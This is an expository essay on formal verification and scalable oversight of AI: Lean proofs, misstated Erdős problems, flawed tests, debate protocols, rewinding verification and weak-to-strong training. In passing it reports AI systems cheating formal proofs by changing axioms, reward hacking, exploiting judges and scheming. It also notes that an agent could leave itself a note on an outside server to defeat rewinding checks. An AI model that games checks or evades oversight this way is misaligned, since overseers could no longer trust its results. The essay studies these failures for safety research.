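A learner given examples or ratings has to guess which concept the specifier had in mind. A formal language, such as a programming language or the notation of mathematical logic, leaves less to guess because every symbol has a fixed definition. If the specifier can write the criterion in such a language, a machine can sometimes check whether a result meets it, even when the result is too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians check proofs this way, using programs called proof assistants.

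### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant that many AI developers use. The user writes a statement as a line of code, followed by a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every one. Suppose earlier lines have established that every multiple of 4 is even, and that 12 is a multiple of 4. The kernel will accept a step that combines these to conclude that 12 is even, because the second fact meets the condition in the first. It would reject the step if the second fact were instead that 12 is a multiple of 3.

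A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof with a million steps as reliably as a short one, so nobody has to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it. An AI system can find the proof by trial and error, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. The reader still has to check the statement being proved and the definitions it uses.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article on a company website, lists three problems that Lean's kernel doesn't catch. The author may have added an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. The author may have left a gap by writing "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. Or the formal statement may differ from the one in the title. The first two are easy to find because a standard command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any "sorry". To find the third, a person must read the formal statement and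 know what it was supposed to say.

An AI system can still exploit a goal written in a formal language. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) calls it "formal proof cheating" when a proof passes because the system changed the axioms or definitions.

### One wrong symbol

Some primes come in pairs that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture says that such pairs never run out, so that however large a number N you choose, there is a pair beyond it. In Lean, this is

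∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime

The symbols mean "for every natural number N there is a natural number p such that p is greater than N, and p is prime, and p + 2 is prime". Now suppose the author writes an arrow, which means "if … then", in place of the first "and":

∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime

In English, this means that for every N there is a p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. It sounds much the same, but you can prove it by always choosing p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, and in logic an "if … then" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, although it uses no facts about primes.

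You can catch the mistake by changing the statement into one you know is false. If you replace p + 2 with p + 1, the first version becomes the claim that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 1 is also prime. This is false, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime. But p = 0 still proves the second version, so something must be wrong with it. A specifier can therefore test a formal statement against cases she understands, but she has to think of a case that exposes the error.

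Lean's conventions can also mislead someone who writes every symbol correctly. Its natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. The statement "exactly one natural number n satisfies n − 5 = 0" is therefore false in Lean, where 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 satisfy the equation as well as 5.

### Right answers to the wrong question

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe giving an AI agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. The agent wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose. Its own checker narrowed them to 212 that might be correct, which mathematicians then reviewed. They found 12 too ambiguous to call right or wrong and graded the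 other 200 as follows.

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct as written, but missed the intended question | 50 |
| Correct, and answered the intended question | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) solved a problem nobody had meant to pose. Usually the agent had chosen the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had told it the website's conventions. "Convolution", for instance, can mean more than one operation. In other cases, the website had copied a problem wrongly or Erdős had left something out. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and the agent correctly solved a non-trivial version of it. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

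A problem that loses a condition often becomes easier, so a system that tries all 700 problems will tend to solve the defective ones first. The 79% therefore doesn't mean that most of the 700 were misstated or ambiguous. Similarly, whenever a specifier keeps only the results that pass a formal check, an unusually large share of those results should exploit a mistake in the specification.

Lean would have helped with some of the grading. Five mathematicians graded the agent's original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted a step that the fifth considered too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Lean would have required the missing details. But it would also have accepted proofs of the 50 misread problems. Feng and colleagues say that an expert still has to judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended meaning.

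A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new. Of the 13 problems the agent answered as intended, 9 already had solutions in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them, problem 397, matches a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

People can sometimes correct a misreading once a proof has exposed it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that settled one version of the problem, though it was unclear whether that version was the intended one. Participants in an online forum worked out which version they considered the real problem. Kevin Barreto, who had obtained the first proof, then used GPT-5.2 Pro to extend it to that version. This worked because people who understood the subject could compare the two versions and say which they wanted.

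### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger collection of results from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Many of them came with Lean proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

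OpenAI found some errors within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A proof assistant's kernel would catch a sign error that breaks a proof, but it wouldn't catch a wrong hypothesis if the conclusion still followed from it.

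In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results, or about 156. They wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and added that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. International Business Times Australia reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

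Still, the Lean proofs mean that people only have to check that 156 statements and their definitions express the intended claims. That is much less work than refereeing 156 proofs, and more people are qualified to do it. For the remaining 216 or so results, someone has to check both the statements and the proofs.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

A month earlier, OpenAI had claimed a more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with a version in Lean. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes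 Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

Here too, a missing condition could make the statement trivial. Consider a flow whose velocity at the point (x, y, z) and time t is

(x, y, −2z) / (1 − t)

This satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations with a suitable pressure. It is smooth at the start, and its speed becomes infinite at t = 1. It doesn't solve the prize problem, which excludes flows with infinite energy. Here the fluid moves faster the further out you go, so its total energy is infinite from the start. If a formal statement left out the conditions that exclude such flows, a proof of a few lines would pass the kernel and appear to settle the question. OpenAI describes a flow whose energy stays finite, but readers still have to confirm that the Lean statement contains every condition of the official problem.

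Reports differ on whether the problem is now solved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated it as solved but noted a controversy. International Business Times Australia reported in September that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. In October, Mint still called the proof a proposed solution. The institute could not decide quickly in any case, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

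### When tests are the specification

Most software has no complete formal specification, so developers use tests instead. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. An AI system changes the project's code to fix a reported issue, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests that were hidden from it.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A test can do this by, for example, requiring a function name that the problem never mentions. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI selected the 138 for how often models failed to solve them, and problems whose tests reject correct work are likely to be in that group. But even if every other problem had perfect tests, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

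Feng and colleagues found overly easy questions in the Erdős experiment because they examined answers that seemed to succeed. OpenAI's audit examined frequent failures, so it found overly strict tests instead. A developer who inspects only the work that passes won't learn how much good work the tests reject.

Tests can also accept bad work. Lu (2026) gives a small example in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*. A program looks up an item by its position in the list alpha, beta, gamma, counting from 0, and must return a default value for any position outside the list. Four tests cover positions 0, 2, 3 and 4. A repair that checks only for positions that are too high passes all four, but it returns gamma, the last item, at position −1. Testing all eight positions from −3 to 4 exposes the mistake. Better checking solves this problem because the specification already defines the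 correct result at −1.

### A choice that checking cannot supply

Lu also proves that better checking can't help when the specification leaves open which of two incompatible goals the person has. A checker is sound for a goal if every output it accepts meets that goal. Suppose the person has one of two goals, R₀ or R₁, the system has no information showing which, and no output meets both. A checker that is sound for both goals must then reject everything, because any output it accepted would have to meet both.

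In Lu's example, a person privately chooses 0 or 1, and the system has to output the same number. More computing power or a stricter checker won't reveal the choice. But anyone who knows the choice could tell the system, and telling it once is enough. The result therefore gives no reason to think that a person must keep supervising the system after stating the goal.

The result rules out the plan of giving a system a vague goal and relying on strict checks to make up for the vagueness. But it applies only if no output meets both goals. If the dementia company can't decide whether to count mild cases, it can ask for a compound that lowers the rate both with and without them. If it can't decide between a product that people take daily and one that they take only once, no single product can meet both goals, so someone has to choose between them.

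### Is proof a social process?

In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification rests on a misunderstanding of why people believe theorems. Mathematicians seldom check a proof symbol by symbol. They explain it to colleagues, look for simpler versions, and use the theorem in other work, where a mistake would tend to cause trouble. The paper describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. Opinion turned against the Japanese result only after a third group produced another proof of the American one.

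De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs would never receive this kind of attention, because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read. They also objected that a program begins with an informal idea of what someone needs, and that no formal method can verify the step from this idea to a formal specification.

One reply to the first objection is that a machine can read the dull proofs while people examine the machine. A proof assistant's kernel is short enough for many people to study, and others can write independent checkers and run the same proofs through them. For example, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales and a large team then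 built a formal proof, which proof assistants checked in full, and published it in 2017.

This reply seems right about the correctness of proofs, but it doesn't answer the second objection. The forum participants who decided what Erdős problem 728 meant took part in the kind of social process De Millo and colleagues described. Mathematicians also want to understand a proof so that they can use its ideas elsewhere, and Mint reports that some doubt whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough for this.

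Some researchers use AI systems to help turn informal ideas into formal specifications. In the method of Rehan and colleagues, a language model takes a goal such as responding correctly to a sudden obstacle on the road, breaks it into conditions, merges those that overlap and translates them into logical rules, with a brief explanation of each translation. A separate program then checks whether the rules contradict each other or violate stated safety requirements. Rehan and colleagues tried this in two driving scenarios, as a proof of concept. If every rule and requirement left out cyclists, however, the program would find no contradiction, and a person would have to notice the omission.

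### Formalising the dementia request

The company could write its main criterion as an inequality:

r_c(30) < r_p(30)

In the inequality, r_c(30) is the share of people taking the compound who have dementia after thirty years, and r_p(30) is the share among similar people taking a placebo. Writing the inequality in Lean would force the requester to settle details that the one-sentence request left open, such as how to count people who die before year thirty. But Lean has no information about any patient, so to prove the inequality, someone would have to supply premises about what the compound does.

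Suppose the supplier assumes that everyone without dementia develops it at the same constant rate, h per year. Ignoring deaths from other causes, the share with dementia after thirty years is 1 − e^(−30h). If the compound reduces h from 0.010 to 0.008, the share falls from about 26% to about 21%. Lean can verify this calculation. But the supplier would have to include as a premise that the compound reduces h by a fifth for all thirty years, which is what the company wanted to find out. The proof could therefore be valid without providing any evidence that the compound works.

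Other parts of the request are easier to check formally. A program can reject molecules that are too heavy or contain a chemical group the company has banned. The company can also write the trial's analysis in advance, as a program that determines from the final table of diagnoses whether the compound succeeded. It can then use Lean to prove that the program performs the intended calculation. This would prevent anyone from quietly changing the definition of success after seeing the data, but the company would still have to wait for the diagnoses before it could run the analysis.

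## What can stand in for a check the specifier cannot make?

A proof assistant can check the dementia company's arithmetic, but not the supplier's premise that the compound keeps working for thirty years. AI systems could help the company judge that premise, for example by breaking the supplier's case into smaller claims or by arguing about it in front of the company's specialists. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. The company could also train a system on questions whose answers people know, and hope it does equally well on questions whose answers they don't.

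### Breaking a claim into parts

In task decomposition, an AI system splits a claim that people can't judge into several smaller ones, and splits those again until people can judge each piece. Someone then combines the verdicts, working back up to the original claim. The supplier might split its case for the compound into four parts:

- The compound reaches the brain.
- It blocks a certain protein there.
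- Blocking this protein slows memory loss in the first year.
- The slowing lasts for thirty years.

Specialists can test the first three claims in the laboratory or a short trial. The last claim is nearly as hard to judge as the original, but the company now knows that most of the uncertainty is there.

Bowkis and colleagues raise this difficulty for research in general. Existing methods assume that one person can judge every piece clearly and correctly, but experts will still disagree on some pieces. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how often this holds.

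### Debate

Decomposition can produce far more pieces than people have time to judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way around this. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which one won. Each debater attacks the part of the other's argument that looks weakest, and the debate continues about that part alone until the judge can settle it.

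Suppose Alice claims that White can force checkmate within five moves from some chess position. A written proof has to cover every reply Black could make. If Black has 30 legal moves at each of four turns, the proof covers up to 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play. In a debate, Alice plays White and Bob, who doubts her, plays Black. The judge watches at most nine moves in total and checks whether the last one is checkmate. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when her claim is true.

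Irving and his co-authors proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A certificate for a problem in NP is like a debate in which only one side speaks. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. It is also about what perfect debaters would do, and doesn't show that training produces such debaters.

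### Arguments that are too hard to refute

An honest debater with limited computing power can know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

Let N be the product of two 1000-digit primes, and suppose Alice falsely claims that N is prime. She points out that if N weren't prime, it would have a factor below 10¹⁰⁰⁰. She then splits the numbers below 10¹⁰⁰⁰ into a lower and an upper half and claims that neither half contains a factor, which she can do without knowing where the factors are. Bob knows from a remainder test that N isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he guesses which claim to dispute, Alice halves that range and makes the same claims about the new halves. He has to guess correctly about 3,300 times in a row to reach a factor, and one wrong guess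 leaves him disputing a true claim.

In this case, Bob could win by asking the judge to do the remainder test. He would have no such option if the judge couldn't follow his reasons for doubting Alice.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem by restricting the arguments Alice may use. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, using a rule for combining them that everyone accepted beforehand. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the sub-claims, in which case she loses, or pick one sub-claim to debate further.

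In their example, a claim counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If her conclusion is false, at most half really do, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she listed. His chance of picking a lie is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the outcome, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can therefore object that her argument is too sensitive.

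Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number ρ, the "fractional block sensitivity", which is 4 in the two-thirds case. Bob can always choose sub-claims so that his chance of hitting a false one is at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, his chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the bottom level has 970,299 claims, but a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false one. If Bob repeats the debate 191 times, his chance of catching Alice is at least 95%.

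An earlier method, prover–estimator debate, covers the same class of problems but guarantees correct results only on average over many questions. The strategy Bob needs in it may also depend on Alice's in a complicated way. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on each question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about how human judgement works, no protocol can find the false claim by asking a human judge substantially fewer than ρᵈ questions.

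That limit matters because much ordinary reasoning is sensitive. If a conclusion needs all 99 of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 99, and Bob has only a 1 in 99 chance at each level. Alice's argument about N needs both halves to be true at each level, so ρ is 2, but over 3,300 levels his chance is 1 in 2³³⁰⁰. Li and colleagues reply that we should be suspicious of any argument that relies on uncertain human judgement at every step and fails if one step is wrong. That is good advice, but it doesn't help someone whose only argument has this form.

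### Checking one system without an opponent

Debate also assumes two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful, as Chen, Kalai and Xi point out in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). The dementia company might not have a system that would argue for the truth. For instance, two copies of the same model could share a mistaken belief about the compound.

Chen, Kalai and Xi study what a person can verify by questioning a single untrusted system, called the prover. Computer scientists have long known how to do this for ordinary computations, but the classical methods need a full mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore treat human judgement as an "oracle", something that answers questions but whose inner workings can't be inspected.

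Their method works when the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers were different. Suppose a system has drafted a long contract, and whether the contract is acceptable depends on an expert's opinion of thousands of passages. One version of the method has four steps:

- The system works out every opinion the expert would give, and sends a short code that prevents it from changing the list later.
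- It proves, using standard cryptography, that these opinions lead to the verdict "acceptable".
- The person picks 2/ε of the passages at random, and the system reveals what it listed for them.
- The expert judges those passages, and the person rejects the contract if any opinion differs from the list.

If the verdict is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed opinions must be false. With ε = 1%, the expert judges 200 passages, and the chance of missing every false opinion is below 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Repeating the procedure lowers this chance.

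Such a method can't exist for every computation, because when the result depends on every answer being right, the person has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that people can often make a task robust by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several experts. This handles scattered mistakes, but on a hard-to-supervise task the method would still confirm a mistake that the experts share.

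In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work of checking by saving and restoring the AI model's state. The person asks the model about one passage, restores it to its earlier state and asks about another. Since the model has no memory of the earlier question, it can't adjust its answers to fit together. In their experiment, the oracle was a small program that recognises handwritten digits, and the largest computation used 2²⁶, or about 67 million, of its answers. The verifier typically needed about 76 of them. Checking was faster than redoing the computation when the computation used more than about seven million answers, and took an eighth of the time at the largest size.

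The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that isn't restored with it. For example, an agent that can write to an outside server could leave itself a note there.

### When nobody can describe the computation

All these protocols assume that somebody can describe how to get from individual judgements to the result, even if the computation would take too long to carry out. Chen, Kalai and Xi end their paper with the case where nobody can give such a description, under the heading "Verifying tasks that we don't know how to do". They ask whether a protocol for this case is possible and leave the question open.

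The dementia company is in this position. It can describe how to calculate a result from a finished trial, but it knows of no procedure that starts with a molecule, asks specialists many questions they can answer today, and ends with the rate of dementia thirty years later. If it had one, it could use these protocols to skip most of the questions.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to the whole approach. Most theory treats AI systems as people with more computing power, but Lechner and colleagues think an AI's advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. A supplier's system might have learned from patterns in millions of patient records that a certain protein stops mattering after ten years. A cleverly chosen sub-claim doesn't help a judge who can't find out whether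 it is true.

Lechner and colleagues also ask whether debaters could learn what the judge considers correct, which earlier work mostly took for granted. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standard and learn from each debate only whether the judge accepted the proposed answer. They show that competition is not always the better way to train debaters by constructing cases in which debaters who oppose each other can never learn the right answers, but debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

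The judge's own mistakes can also lead the debaters to make many more. For any constant d above 1, there are problems that the debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but where k misjudged debates lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labels, k wrong labels cause roughly k extra mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much a few bad verdicts would harm a typical training run.

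### Experiments with human judges

The largest recent experiment with people gives debate moderate support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people as judges on ten scientific and technological subjects that few non-experts know about, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, the comparison condition, one copy argued for an assigned answer and the judge could ask it questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time.

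| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate and weighted voting were statistically significant. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject, which helps explain the low starting scores. But a single judge who had read a debate was still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Judges who were very confident afterwards were more reliable, so a specifier could give their verdicts more weight.

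Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. They say the benefit carried over, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

AI judges gave mixed results. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance. AI judges looked more promising in an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). With debate, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The human judges, who assessed claims about COVID-19, became 6.9% more accurate after a debate and 1.3% less accurate after consultancy.

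Both studies show that debate helps more than an adviser who argues for an assigned side. This is a weak comparison, because the obvious alternative to debate is to ask a good model what it thinks, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls open consultancy. In that paper's two experiments, people who received extra assistance did no better overall than people who only consulted the model. According to the paper, there was no known published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The experiment by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because its consultants had to defend whichever answer they were given.

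Open consultancy works well when the model is usually right and honest, but people want oversight for the cases when it isn't. A fair test would need a model that is often wrong on questions where people can't detect the error, and researchers who know the correct answers.

Debate may also become less reliable as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and the party game Mafia. For a given skill gap between the overseer and the system, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the system became stronger.

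Some researchers now use debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, one group reported in 2026 that training with debate reduced reward hacking (getting high scores without doing what the developers wanted) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Another group used debate to improve a model's mathematical reasoning, but its debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

There is little sign of these methods in commercial use. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found "no documented case" of a leading AI developer using such a protocol in production. The closest example may be one that Li and colleagues mention, in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism during large-scale training for mathematical reasoning. Developers could also be using debate without publishing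 it.

Bodkin and colleagues think the amount of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research, who must explain it without AI help. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. This would catch people approving what they haven't read, but not a mistake that everyone who has read the work would also make.

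### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The other substitute for a check is to rely on a model to learn more than its supervisor can teach. OpenAI researchers introduced an experimental version of this in 2023, called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model, standing in for a person, labels a set of questions and gets some wrong. A larger model trains on those labels, and the researchers then test it against the correct answers, which they already have.

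They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

(achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model scores 60%. The larger model scores 72% after training on the small model's labels, and would score 80%, the ceiling, after training on correct labels. It has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling. If it had copied all the small model's mistakes, it would have recovered none of the gap.

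A student can surpass its teacher in this way because scattered mistakes are hard to predict. The larger model may already represent what the correct labels have in common, and it learns to use that more easily than it learns a long list of exceptions. But if the teacher always makes the same mistake on the same kind of question, the student can learn that mistake too. In the 2023 work, a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, which then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

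Those models are now old, and AI agents have since taken over some of the research. Anthropic reports that its agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven, according to a news article (Jengar, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*).

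A score of 97% shows that a strong model can learn almost everything from a weak teacher on tasks where the answers are known. Calculating the score requires those answers, because both the model's performance and the ceiling are measured against them. If the company trained a system on its specialists' opinions about compounds, it could measure only how often the system agreed with them. More disagreement could mean either that the system had learned to correct the specialists' mistakes or that it had learned badly.

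### Signals that need no labels

In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and other researchers trained a language model without a teacher. They had the model label examples itself, and searched for a set of labels in which each was easy for the model to predict from the others and none contradicted another. On several standard tasks, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. This suggests that a model can already have a concept that people would otherwise teach it.

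The method can only bring out concepts that are already natural to the model, so it won't reveal, for example, that you prefer poems that mention the sun. Like the earlier search for activations that track truth, it can also arrive at mistaken beliefs, because a set of mistaken beliefs can be just as consistent as a set of true ones.

A different signal comes from comparing models. A model's own confidence is a poor guide when it is confidently wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, therefore measure how surprising one model's answer is to another. If the second model gives the successive pieces of the answer the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the surprise is

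exp( −(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T )

For an answer with only one piece, the surprise is 1/p, where p is the probability a second model gives that answer. In the paper's example, a model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. If the second model had given "1942" a probability of 2%, the surprise would be 50. At 80%, it would be 1.25.

The tests measured how well this signal ranks wrong answers above right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the signal averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be more capable. In one case, two models of about the same size from different developers scored 0.90. But when Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions and Qwen-7B checked the answers, Llama's own uncertainty ranked them better.

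Disagreement between models is easy to check for, and a specifier can use it to decide which answers to examine more closely. Agreement is less informative, because models that learned from similar text can share a misconception. For example, two models trained on the physics of 1880 would have wrongly agreed that the aether exists. The models in the experiment were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to current frontier systems.

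### From a training task to the real one

Bowkis and colleagues ask whether these substitutes are good enough for a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. That research would produce an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate looks good, people deploy the system, which then helps assess its successor.

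They argue that mistakes in this research could be harder to catch than human mistakes, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss, agents make mistakes no person would think to look for, and there is more work to review. Some solutions may also depend on arguments or concepts that people can't follow. The agents are likely to make the same mistakes as each other because they share internal settings and training data.

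Shared mistakes matter when someone combines the results. Suppose ten papers each have a one in ten chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a one in twenty chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, the chance is at least one in twenty. The combined estimate can therefore be far too optimistic even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues say existing oversight methods don't handle this well, because debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument rather than into uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

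Most sciences recover from such errors because later experiments expose them. Here, the experiment that exposes the error may be the deployment of a dangerous system. Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect that reviewers miss errors by agents and errors by people at different rates, but they don't measure the difference.

One response is to train agents on an easier task that people can score. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues give three conditions for this to work:

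- Doing well on the training task reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
- This link still holds when the agent moves from training to real use.
- The agent's performance also holds up when it makes that move.

They are less worried about the last two conditions, because developers can keep training an agent while people are using it. The first condition is harder to establish. An agent could become excellent at predicting the results of honesty tests that don't measure honesty. To find out whether this has happened, someone has to either evaluate the agent's work on the true task, which people couldn't do in the first place, or have a theory that reliably predicts how training carries over.

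The company could train a system to predict the known long-term effects of old drugs from their early results. But the system might only learn which kinds of old drug worked, which would help little with a new kind of molecule. Long-term results for new compounds would arrive too late to correct this through further training.

### Ten failures that people can score

Three months after Bowkis and colleagues, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents could do useful alignment research with little help. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery, invented facts and reward hacking. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor each time.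 The agents could see and build on one another's results, and they improved the scores for all ten behaviours.

How much this shows depends on the scoring. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and a perfect score is 1. If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the method has closed 0.75 of the gap. The formula has the same form as the one for weak-to-strong training, but the ceiling here is a perfect benchmark score rather than another model's performance.

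Each kind of behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores. This rewards methods that improve every benchmark. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and if even one benchmark does not improve, the method scores zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified, although small losses could pass.

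The researchers also tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw, where the top method for each behaviour beat the untrained model in all ten cases. The improvements mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents had not just learned to pass particular tests. But beating an untrained model is a modest standard, and a method can meet it without eliminating the behaviour.

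Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while each of the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The geometric mean also makes it easy for an untested idea to score zero. People submitted ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and for three of those seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

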